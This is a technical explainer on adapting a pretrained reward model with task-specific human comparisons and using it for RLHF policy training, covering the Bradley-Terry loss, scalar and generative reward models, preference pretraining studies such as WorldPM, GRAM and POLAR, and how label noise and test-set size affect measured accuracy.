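# Adapting a pretrained reward model to a task with human comparisons, and training a policy against it

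## What a reward model is and what it means to adapt one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number indicating how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgements of which of two responses is better. They then use its scores to train another model, usually a language model, by reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

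The arrangement lets developers train for qualities that are hard to put into a formula. For example, it is hard to write a rule that separates a faithful summary from a misleading one, but a person who has read the original can usually pick the better of two. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first tried asking people for absolute scores. People struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks. People also often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

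### From a pretrained model to a better policy

Adaptation is a middle step in a process that starts with a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers turn a copy of that model into a general reward model by training it on comparisons that cover many kinds of request. A comparison is one prompt, two responses, and a label that marks which response a person preferred.

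Suppose a developer cares about one task, such as summarising posts from an advice forum. She collects a modest number of comparisons for that task and trains the general reward model further on them. This further training is called adaptation, and it produces the adapted reward model.

The next step is to train the policy, the language model to be improved. The policy responds to new prompts, the adapted reward model scores the responses, and reinforcement learning raises the expected score, with a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The reward model's score is poor evidence that the policy improved, because training optimized that score directly. A better test is to have people compare the new policy's responses with the old one's on prompts not used in training.

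Apart from the adaptation step, this pipeline is several years old. Ziegler and colleagues ran it on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For each passage, their labellers picked the best of four continuations. About 5,000 such choices were enough for a simple style task, on which human raters preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's 86% of the time. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), known as the InstructGPT paper, applied the method to general requests from users. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. The team again measured success mainly by human preference, using prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training.

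In both projects the reward model began as a language model with no experience of scoring anything. Adaptation changes that starting point.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A label records only which response won, so training needs some rule that connects scores to wins. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that item a beats item b is a's share of their combined strength. In the derivation that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, each strength becomes e raised to the power of a score r, so that the score itself can be any number. A line of algebra then gives

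P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Applied to the margin, r_a − r_b, it gives a probability of one half when the margin is zero, and the probability approaches 1 as the margin grows.

To train the reward model, developers choose weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

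loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where log is the natural logarithm. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the comparisons.

If a reward model gives response a a score of 1.2 and response b a score of 0.4, the margin is 0.8, and the predicted probability that a person prefers a is sigmoid(0.8), or about 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the labeller preferred a, and −log 0.31, or about 1.17, if the labeller preferred b. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the margin is one minus the predicted probability of the actual label, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A wrongly ordered pair therefore produces a correction to the scores more than twice as strong as a correctly ordered pair with the same gap.

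The formula uses only the difference between the scores 1.2 and 0.4, so adding 10 to both would leave the probability and the loss unchanged. The amount added can even vary from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by some function of the prompt. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy under the usual training objective. So a score of 3 on a cookery question and a score of 1 on a legal question do not show that the cookery answer is better. Teams often fix the zero point by convention before policy training. The InstructGPT team, for instance, shifted the scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero.

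Scaling the scores, however, changes the predicted probability. Doubling both scores in the example doubles the margin to 1.6 and raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.83, so the labels carry information about how large the gaps between scores should be.

The model also makes a strong assumption that everyone's choices reflect the same hidden scale of quality. Liu and colleagues observe that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the fitted reward.

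### Scalar and generative reward models

Most reward models output one number for each prompt and response. To build such a scalar reward model, developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small layer that maps the network's internal state at the last token to a single score. During training, the network processes the two responses in a comparison separately, and the Bradley–Terry loss then compares their scores.

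A generative reward model keeps the whole language model. It takes an instruction to judge, the prompt and both responses as input, and outputs the letter A if the first response is better or B if the second is. Training raises the probability of the correct letter, just as ordinary language-model training does for the correct next word. If A and B are the only possible outputs, the probability of A is the sigmoid of the difference between the network's raw outputs for the two letters, which is the Bradley–Terry form again. But those raw outputs depend on both responses at once, so the verdicts need not fit a single scale, and the model can prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

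Many recent generative reward models write out some reasoning before the verdict, which requires more of the model they are trained from. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) introduced a set of human-labelled comparisons across diverse tasks and languages, and used it to train both a scalar and a generative reward model. The scalar model started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The generative model, which wrote a critique before scoring, failed when trained from the same starting point, and the team had to switch to a related model that already reasoned before answering.

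Reinforcement learning generally needs a score for one response, while a generative reward model delivers a verdict on two. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, bridge the gap with a reference response, a second answer to the same prompt that serves as a yardstick. During policy training it is the answer that the current policy produces when it always takes the most probable next token. The reward model judges the pair twice, with the new response first and then with the reference first, and the score is the average probability that the new response wins:

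score = ½ × [P(A, with the new response first) + P(B, with the reference first)]

If the new response wins with probability 0.8 in the first order and 0.6 in the second, its score is the average, 0.7. Using both orders helps correct for language models' tendency to favour a response for its position, which is common. For example, if a model gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, a single pass with the new response first would score it 0.9. With both orders, the new response gets 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5. That is the right score when the model's output doesn't depend on what the responses say.

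This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how confident the model is that the new response beats the reference, which can differ from how much better the response is. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RRC* that this mismatch holds generative reward models back. They trained a scalar and a generative model on the same comparisons from the same 3-billion-parameter starting model. The generative model ranked pairs much better, but most of its advantage disappeared when its probabilities were used as rewards. Written reasoning makes the problem worse, because the probability has often collapsed towards 0 or 1 by the time the model reaches its verdict. Slightly better and far better responses then earn nearly the same reward. The researchers instead rank responses against one another, for example by counting how many of the policy's other responses each one beats. Using ranking instead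 of probability-based rewards raised the trained policy's result on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2 from 35.8% to 41.3%.

### Preference accuracy

Both kinds of reward model are usually judged by preference accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response higher. A model that orders 760 of 1,000 test comparisons as the labellers did has a preference accuracy of 76%. Guessing would give 50%. Perfect agreement is not a sensible target, because people disagree with one another. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a model that matched every label in such data would be reproducing noise as well as the labellers' preferences.

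Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores. A margin of 0.01 in the right direction counts the same as a margin of 3, although the two would affect a policy in training quite differently.

A more serious limitation is that preference accuracy is measured on a fixed set of pairs collected before policy training began. As training proceeds, the policy's responses drift away from any the labellers saw. Ziegler and colleagues warned of this shift in 2019 and tried collecting new labels on the policy's outputs during training. For summaries of forum posts, raters preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained only on labels on the original model's outputs, but for the simpler style tasks the new labels made almost no difference.

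Recent experiments give more reason not to assume that a more accurate reward model will train a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that top-scoring models often failed to improve a policy trained from a different base model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that, in creative writing, the judges with higher accuracy on fixed pairs trained the lower-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings.

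### Adaptation

In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues define adaptation as fine-tuning a reward model further on human preferences labelled for a task, then using the result to train a language model "as usual". The loss can stay the same, but the data now comes from one task, and the starting weights come from a model that has already learned to compare responses. For their scalar reward model, Ziegler and colleagues had to initialize the scoring layer randomly and train it entirely on the task's own labels, whereas in adaptation that layer is already trained. The *GRAM* adaptation experiments measure the adapted models' preference accuracy but do not train a policy against them.

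One reason to adapt a reward model is that labels are scarce. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human judgements for summarisation, and even the researchers agreed on the best of four options only about 60% of the time. The InstructGPT team screened its contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Few teams can do all of this for every new task. A general reward model should already have learned what most tasks have in common, such as the need to address the question, so a team can use its new labels for what is specific to the task.

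The other reason is that tasks differ in what counts as good. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to compare continuations of passages from the same collection of books for two projects. Labellers chose the more cheerful continuation in one and the more vividly descriptive in the other, so no single scoring could have served both. Standards can also change within a project. The InstructGPT labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), developers typically have to train a new reward model or retrain an old one to handle preferences from new people or new domains. The paper also examines leaving the weights unchanged and showing the model example comparisons in its prompt. It concludes that when the examples record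 only which response won, this method cannot work for people whose preferences the model has not seen before, even with unlimited data.

Some developers use a general reward model without adapting it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training a language model, takes its rewards from the public model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and adds a penalty for long responses but no new human labels. This is reasonable for a general assistant, because the reward model's broad training roughly matches the policy's intended use. It is harder to justify for a narrow task with its own standards.

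Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. However, Liu and colleagues conclude that an explicit reward model can have the advantage when the main concern is making the most of limited data.

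## Starting models trained to be adapted, and the labels they save

The number of task comparisons a developer needs depends largely on what her reward model learned in earlier training. Human comparisons are expensive, so researchers have tried cheaper data for that training, including votes on internet forums and unlabelled pairs of responses. To test whether it helps, they usually fine-tune the resulting model and an ordinary language model on the same small set of task comparisons, then compare the two models' preference accuracy.

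### Pretraining on forum votes

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a training stage called preference model pre-training between language-model pretraining and fine-tuning on human preferences. This stage used millions of comparisons from public websites, while the fine-tuning sets typically had thousands or tens of thousands.

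Most of the comparisons, 5.8 million, came from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. Each paired two answers to the same question and ranked them by upvotes, with a bonus for an answer the asker had accepted. Another 1.1 million came from Reddit and paired comment threads that differed only in the last comment, again ranked by upvotes. The remaining 1.4 million came from Wikipedia. When an editor had undone suspected vandalism, the restored text counted as better than the text it replaced.

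The team then fine-tuned models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on smaller datasets: summaries that people had compared, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and five sets of ethical judgements. With 500 task comparisons, the extra stage clearly raised average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters but didn't help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still gained, but less. That makes sense if pretraining supplies knowledge the model would otherwise have to learn from task labels, because more labels leave less for pretraining to add. The pretraining data also didn't need to resemble the task data. Stack Exchange answers helped even though they have little in common with summaries of forum posts.

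During the extra stage, Askell and colleagues gave equal weight to the preference loss and an ordinary language-modelling loss on the better text of each pair. With the preference loss alone, pretraining helped when task comparisons were very scarce but eventually did worse than no preference pretraining. They suspect that a model trained only to pick winners relies on superficial features such as length, and that training it to predict the text as well counteracts this.

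Later measurements support the suspicion about length. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on 15 million Stack Exchange comparisons. Very early in training, a model ordered 82% of pairs correctly when the better answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. With more training, accuracy slowly rose on pairs where the shorter answer was better and held steady on the others. So a model with little preference training may have learned mostly to prefer longer answers.

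### Good and bad labels transfer better than rankings

Askell's team found a better way to train on upvote rankings than the natural one, which is to teach the model to score the higher-ranked answer above the lower one. They turned each comparison into two new ones by putting the word "good" or "bad" in front of a text. If A had beaten B, the model learned to score "good: A" above "bad: A", and "bad: B" above "good: B", so it never had to compare A with B directly.

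Pretraining on these good/bad comparisons beat pretraining on the original rankings by an average of 5 percentage points after 500 task comparisons, and by 2 points after 5,000. This surprised some of the team, because reward models are ultimately used to rank. Their explanation is that ranking pretraining teaches the model a specific place for every text in an order. A new task may need a very different order, so fine-tuning must "unscramble" the old one before it can build the new one. Good/bad labels teach the model a looser scale, which leaves fine-tuning less to undo.

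They tested the idea on artificial data with no language in it. They gave 676 two-letter symbols a random ranking, then made four scrambled versions by swapping random symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. They pretrained one model on each version and fine-tuned all of them on the original ranking. Models pretrained on more scrambled rankings needed more comparisons to learn the original, and beyond a certain amount of scrambling they did worse than a model with no pretraining. A model pretrained only on whether a symbol belonged in the top or bottom half did about as well as one pretrained on a moderately scrambled ranking.

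A developer who starts from a badly matched general reward model can therefore need more labels than she would without it. If the model has learned to prefer thorough answers and her task calls for one-line answers, her first few hundred comparisons may go mainly towards reversing that preference. The symbols experiment doesn't show how often real tasks are this badly mismatched, and the language tasks in the same paper mostly benefited from pretraining.

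### Fine-tuning sets of different sizes

Askell's team had only small fine-tuning sets and measured accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind. The *WorldPM* team, from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, varied the fine-tuning set size much more widely and tested on a broad range of public benchmarks.

They first compared sources by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 comparisons from each of three sites. Stack Exchange gave better accuracy than Reddit or Quora on all five benchmarks. Comparisons from its mathematics board alone worked almost as well as comparisons from the whole site, even on benchmarks about general chat. So at least some of what a model learns from forum votes has little to do with the topic.

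After training the models on all 15 million comparisons, the team fine-tuned them on three public preference sets with about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. For each set, they also fine-tuned a model of the same size that had not gone through the forum stage. The table gives some of the results for the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters. Each cell shows per cent accuracy, adjusted for length and formatting, first without the forum stage and then with it.

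| What the test asks | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which mathematics answer is correct (PPE benchmark) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Which code is correct (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Which answer is off-topic or wrong (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Which chatbot answer a user preferred (PPE benchmark) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

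The benefit of the forum stage shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows. Averaged over the eight tests with objectively correct answers, it was 5.2 points for the smallest set, 3.3 for the middle one and 0.8 for the largest. The model trained on 7,000 comparisons with the forum stage beat the model trained on 100,000 without it on 16 of the 18 accuracy tests. The saving in labels therefore looks large, though its exact size is unclear because the two sets differ in quality as well as size.

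The gain is much smaller where people's tastes decide the answer, and it never reached 2 points on users' choices between chatbot answers. During pretraining, extra forum data also didn't lower the model's loss on tests of this kind, while the loss kept falling on tests of factual errors and, for the largest model, on tests of correctness. The team guesses that forum pretraining gradually makes a model neutral about length and formatting, whereas many of the people and AI judges who label such tests like long, heavily formatted answers. So a developer whose task is mainly about tone or style should expect less help from a starting model like this than a developer who cares about factual errors.

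The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the tests with objectively correct answers, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved on only some. This effect of size is consistent with the threshold in Askell's experiments, although the two teams measured different things.

All three fine-tuning sets and the benchmarks cover many kinds of request. The results therefore show that preference pretraining helps a model learn more from a small preference set, but they don't directly show that it helps a model adapt to one narrow task.

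### Learning from pairs that nobody has labelled

Forum votes are free, but they cover only what people vote on. Unlabelled pairs of responses are easier to get, because a developer can have a language model write two answers to any prompt. The generative reward model GRAM, from Wang and colleagues, learns from such pairs before learning from preferences.

In the first stage, the model reads a prompt and learns to write both responses, one after the other. The loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the pair, which splits into two parts:

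loss = −log P(a | prompt) − log P(b | prompt, a)

The first term is ordinary training on a response. The second term trains the model to predict response b given response a, so it has to learn how two answers to the same prompt relate. Neither term uses a label for which response is better. The second stage trains the model as a generative reward model in the usual way, on general preference data with slightly softened labels.

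The researchers built versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used a sample of 400,000 comparisons from a public collection called Unified-Feedback, and simulated unlabelled data in the first stage by ignoring the labels. Skipping the first stage lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, by 3.9 points. Keeping the first stage but dropping the second term of its loss lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and the drop was larger when they adapted the model to summarisation. This is decent evidence that seeing responses in pairs helps beyond the extra practice with text.

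Using a generative model also helped on comparisons from a new source. The researchers trained ordinary scalar and generative models on the same comparisons. On held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback, the 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 69.3% and the generative model 66.8%. On RewardBench, whose comparisons come from elsewhere, the generative model scored 80.0% and the scalar model 74.1%. The smaller models showed the same pattern.

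Their explanation is that the scalar model learns directly to map one response to one number under a strong training signal, so a capable language model can easily fit the quirks of its training labels. The generative model has to process an instruction and two responses in one sequence, and they argue that this harder, more varied problem pushes it towards rules that also work on other data.

Remedies for overfitting give this account only mixed support.

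Adding a language-modelling loss, a common way to reduce overfitting, raised the larger scalar model's RewardBench accuracy from 74.1% to 77.4%, which is consistent with the explanation. But it lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 72.8% to 71.2%.

A developer who adapts a reward model has reason to care about both kinds of test. A scalar model may score well on her held-out task comparisons because they resemble the training set, but the policy's responses will resemble that set less and less as the policy is trained.

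### Learning curves for summarisation and harmlessness

The GRAM paper tests adaptation most directly. It fine-tunes the finished model on 0, 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 or 10,000 comparisons from one task, then measures accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same task. The two tasks are judging summaries and judging which of two responses is less harmful. For reference, the paper also fine-tunes ordinary Llama chat models on the same small sets, and trains other reward models on all the data available for each task, which is 92,000 comparisons for summarisation and 42,000 for harmlessness.

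With 3,000 summarisation comparisons, the adapted model reached 75.6% accuracy, about 2 points below the 77.8% reached by the model trained on all 92,000. It used roughly one-thirtieth of the labels. GRAM also outperformed the other starting models across the range of set sizes on both tasks.

The saving in labels on each new task depends on the general comparisons that someone had to collect for GRAM's second stage, which can be reused across many tasks. Summarisation was also probably not new to the model. The general data in a related experiment included summaries, which the researchers had to filter out to train a model without them. Three thousand comparisons may be less effective on a task that the general data doesn't cover.

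### How much a matching domain helps

In that related experiment, Wang and colleagues measured how much the match matters. They pretrained three models on 100,000 unlabelled pairs each, then fine-tuned them all on the same 5,000 labelled summarisation comparisons. The model pretrained only on pairs of summaries reached 74.7% accuracy. The model pretrained on general data that included some summaries reached 71.6%, and the one pretrained on general data with anything related to summarisation removed reached 67.4%. A model with no such pretraining reached 56.5%, not far above guessing.

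So unrelated pairs added about 11 points, and pairs from the right domain added another 7. Even a badly matched starting model is much better than none, and a developer who can generate unlabelled responses to her own prompts can get much of the benefit of a close match without paying for labels.

She can also search for matching comparisons in data that other people have already labelled. In *LRHP*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to represent each comparison as a list of numbers, so that comparisons expressing similar preferences end up close together. They took a few thousand examples of the preference they wanted, helpfulness or harmlessness, and searched a pool drawn from nine public datasets for the comparisons nearest to those examples. They trained a reward model on the 80,000 nearest, then fine-tuned it on a limited set of comparisons for the target preference.

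For helpfulness, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 70.5% without the extra comparisons to 75.1% with selected ones. Randomly chosen comparisons raised it only to 71.2%, so most of the gain came from the selection. Adding 80,000 selected comparisons worked better than adding 100,000, perhaps because the last 20,000 were less relevant.

These findings seem to conflict with the strong results on general benchmarks of models trained on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board. The explanation may be that models mostly learn general qualities from forum votes, such as being correct and staying on topic, which broad benchmarks measure. A narrow task adds other standards. For example, a good summary has to leave things out, and a model is unlikely to learn what to leave out from answers to math questions.

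### Adding written reasons

A label records which response won but not why. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to GRAM, tries to supply the missing reasons without paying people to write them. It first trained a separate model to explain a given verdict, using HelpSteer3, a collection of about 40,500 comparisons with feedback written by the human annotators. It then used this explainer to write reasons for 1 million existing comparisons that had labels but no explanations, and trained the reward model to write a reason before giving its verdict.

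The researchers then ran three rounds of self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. In each round, the reward model judged a fresh batch of unlabelled pairs, the explainer wrote a reason for each verdict, and the researchers retrained the reward model on the enlarged collection. Because this can train the model on its own mistakes, they took a majority vote over several runs and kept only the 500,000 most confident verdicts from each batch of 750,000. Keeping either 300,000 or 700,000 made the final model worse.

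Both the reasons and the unlabelled data helped. The full 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle differences. A version that learned from the same sources without writing reasons scored 80.4%.

The adaptation test used science and engineering (STEM) questions and programming tasks. With 1,000 STEM comparisons, the adapted model was 17.1 points more accurate than a generative model trained directly on the same comparisons. It also stayed ahead of the other starting models as the number of comparisons rose to 4,000 for STEM and 8,000 for programming.

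However, the 17-point figure probably overstates the method's benefit. The STEM and programming comparisons came from HelpSteer3, which was also used to train the explainer. The general model's training recipe also ended with fine-tuning on HelpSteer3, so the model had probably been exposed to these annotators' standards before it saw the 1,000 comparisons. A task with different annotators, who had a different idea of quality, would be a harder test and closer to what most developers face.

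### Pretraining without any standard of quality

The unscrambling problem suggests a more radical approach, in which pretraining does not commit the reward model to any standard of quality. Almost every standard has an opposite that reverses the ranking. For example, some tasks call for detail and others for brevity. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. Their reward model, POLAR, learns only to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model.

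POLAR first trains on sets of three responses to the same prompt, two from one model and the third from another, with the models drawn from a large pool. It scores two responses at a time and learns, using the Bradley–Terry loss, to score two responses from the same model higher than two from different models. Human preferences are used only afterwards, in fine-tuning. People rank three responses to a prompt, and POLAR learns to score the best and second-best as a closer match than the best and worst.

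To use POLAR as a reward model, a developer supplies a good reference answer to each prompt, and POLAR scores new responses by how closely they match it. With 7 billion parameters, it beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points in the researchers' preference tests. On creative writing, it scored 85.5%, compared with 57.9% for the strongest earlier models. However, someone has to write the reference answers or obtain them from a stronger model. If a task needs thousands of them for policy training, that work could cancel out the savings from collecting fewer comparisons.

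Other recent work trains reward models without annotators. *WildReward* (2026) trained general reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the feedback contained in real conversations between users and chatbots. These models matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that Fan and colleagues trained a text reward model without labels, by treating the real continuation of a web page as the better response and continuations taken from other examples as worse. These models are candidates for adaptation because training them requires no annotation, but the results are on general benchmarks and give little evidence of how many task labels the models would save.

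### Did anyone train a policy against the adapted model?

All the adaptation curves above measure preference accuracy. Askell and colleagues did not train a policy, though they expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the reward model's ability to recognise good responses. The GRAM and GRAM-R² papers trained policies, but only against their general reward models and on general instructions.

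LRHP comes closer. It used its reward models, fine-tuned for helpfulness and harmlessness, to train policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and GPT-4 compared the results with the starting policy. Reward models trained on the selected comparisons produced better policies than those trained on random ones, so in this case, at least, the gain in accuracy carried over to the policies.

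The POLAR paper also reports results for policies trained against its fine-tuned reward model. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4% to 56.3%, and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 64.5% to 70.5%. These figures compare each policy with its own starting point, so they show that the reward model is usable but not how much its pretraining contributed.

The *WorldPM* experiment isolates that contribution better. It fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same in-house preference data, one with the forum stage and one without, and trained a 32-billion-parameter policy against each. The policy trained with the forum-pretrained model scored higher on all eight benchmarks. On in-house tests, forum pretraining raised the code score from 56.6 to 64.5 and the creative writing score from 73.5 to 78.1. On the public AlpacaEval benchmark, where both policies scored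 about 91, the difference was only 0.1 points.

Their experiments with the public preference sets also show that a more accurate reward model is not always more useful. The team used best-of-n sampling, in which a chat model wrote 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked one. For the 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on 800,000 comparisons, the forum stage raised accuracy on 17 of 18 tests but lowered the selected responses' AlpacaEval score from 53.2 to 51.0. After a correction for length, the two scores were almost identical, at 46.2 and 46.3, so the drop probably occurred because the forum-pretrained model picked shorter responses and AlpacaEval's AI judge favours long ones.

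## Collecting and splitting comparisons for the task

A good pretrained reward model reduces the number of comparisons a developer has to collect, but the model still has to learn anything specific to her task from them. She also needs to keep some out of training, because testing on those is her most direct check on whether the adaptation worked.

### What the comparisons need to contain

The prompts should come from the task itself, ideally from a log of real requests. A developer of a medical assistant might collect comparisons on short factual questions, while patients later send long, worried descriptions of their symptoms. The adapted reward model will then probably score responses to those messages by its old general standard, because the new comparisons included nothing like them. Developers without a log have to invent realistic prompts. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from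 Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) needed questions that call for a long research report, so they generated them from a graph of linked facts and then had GPT-5 rewrite them the way a user might ask.

The responses should resemble what the policy will write. Lambert recommends collecting them from the policy's own family of models, because each model has its own writing style. With responses from elsewhere, the reward model may learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of how good it is. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case, a dataset that always paired a response from a very small Qwen model with one from a much larger Qwen model and marked the larger model's response as better. Training on it raised a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 10 points, whereas training on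 random pairs from a pool of 30 models raised it by 28 points.

The pairs also need a suitable range of quality. Lv's team removed reports with clear factual errors and kept the best two for each question, because a pair with an obvious winner teaches a model little about fine distinctions. But the reward model is then trained on few serious errors, which the policy may well produce during its own training. It seems sensible to include a few bad responses.

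Labellers have to be able to tell which response is better. A person who can't check a drug dose will judge by something else, such as how thorough the answer looks, and the reward model will learn that instead. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery and the opening words of a response among the things that sway labellers. Lv and colleagues recruited 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer can also send each comparison to the labeller whose expertise should add the most.

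Written criteria help labellers choose consistently when good qualities conflict, for example when one answer is accurate but curt and the other is friendly but vague. Without them, each labeller applies a personal standard, and the reward model learns a blend of these standards that may suit nobody. But the criteria can also bias labellers towards the answer a developer hopes for. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, asked for overall preference and avoided implying that a more personal answer was better.

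Discussion between labellers can also increase agreement. When *EditScore* (2025) had pairs of labellers discuss edited images before ranking them, full agreement on one of its criteria improved by 12%.

Ratings would be a poor substitute for comparisons. Ziegler's team found that people struggle to score consistently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements on a five-point scale, some annotators gave extreme scores to 10% of items and others to as many as 81%. Annotators' rankings were more alike when they compared items in pairs than when they rated them.

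### How label noise lowers measured accuracy

Even good labellers make mistakes. Suppose a reward model picks the truly better response with probability a, and each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the model's errors. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

A model with a true accuracy of 85%, tested on labels of which 20% are wrong, scores 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71, or 71%. A perfect model would score only 80%. Label noise also shrinks the differences between models by a factor of 1 − 2p, where p is the label error rate, so a true improvement of 5 points would show up as 3. A developer who sees 71% might buy more training data when the main problem is the test labels.

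She can estimate p from how often labellers agree. Two people who each make independent errors with probability p agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which is 68% when p is 20%. Measured agreement rates are often close to this. In Lv's dataset, at least three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs of reports, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples.

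People sometimes change their preference when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement among their experts as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on the data. That limit may be too low, because their labels are majority votes, which are more reliable than one expert's opinion. If experts err independently, 71.4% agreement implies that each is wrong on 17% of pairs. The majority of three would then be wrong on 8%, and a perfect model could score 92%.

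The limit would be about 71% if experts always agreed on some pairs and were evenly split on the rest, because the majority vote on an evenly split pair is random and no model can predict it. The actual limit is probably between this figure and the higher one, and perhaps nearer 71%, since *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that disagreement is concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts. The best model in Lv's experiments scored 65.7%, which is close to the lower limit but far below the higher one.

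Extra labels for the same pair are most useful in the test set. If three labellers each make independent errors 20% of the time, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time, and a model with a true accuracy of 85% scores 78% against the majority labels, compared with 71% against a single labeller's. In the training set, the same money may be better spent on new pairs, because random errors partly cancel out. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the training labels in HH-RLHF, a large public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making half of the training labels random lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%.

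Label errors are still a concern, because they have less chance to cancel in a small task set. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the margins also shrank steadily as the researchers swapped more labels, though preference accuracy barely reflected this. Errors that labellers share don't cancel at all, so if everyone favours the longer answer, more labels will only strengthen the learned preference for length.

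Many teams drop the pairs that labellers dispute. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five annotations per pair, kept the three most similar, and removed pairs where these were still far apart or averaged out to no preference. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it was bound to rise because the team had discarded most of the disagreement.

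Removing unclear comparisons is reasonable for training data, but it leaves only the clear cases in a test set. Two good responses from the same policy are often hard to separate, so a model's accuracy on the filtered pairs will probably overstate how well it ranks such responses. A developer can report accuracy separately for the clear pairs and the full set.

### How large the test set should be

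Perfect labels would still leave sampling error. For an accuracy of a measured on n independent comparisons, the 95% interval is roughly

± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

At 71% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way with 300 test comparisons, 3 points with 1,000, and 1 point with about 7,900. Test sets are often small. *HelpSteer2-Preference* has 352 validation pairs. Lv's test set has about 565, and for one of the trained models, the full method beat a simpler version by 0.9 points, or about five comparisons.

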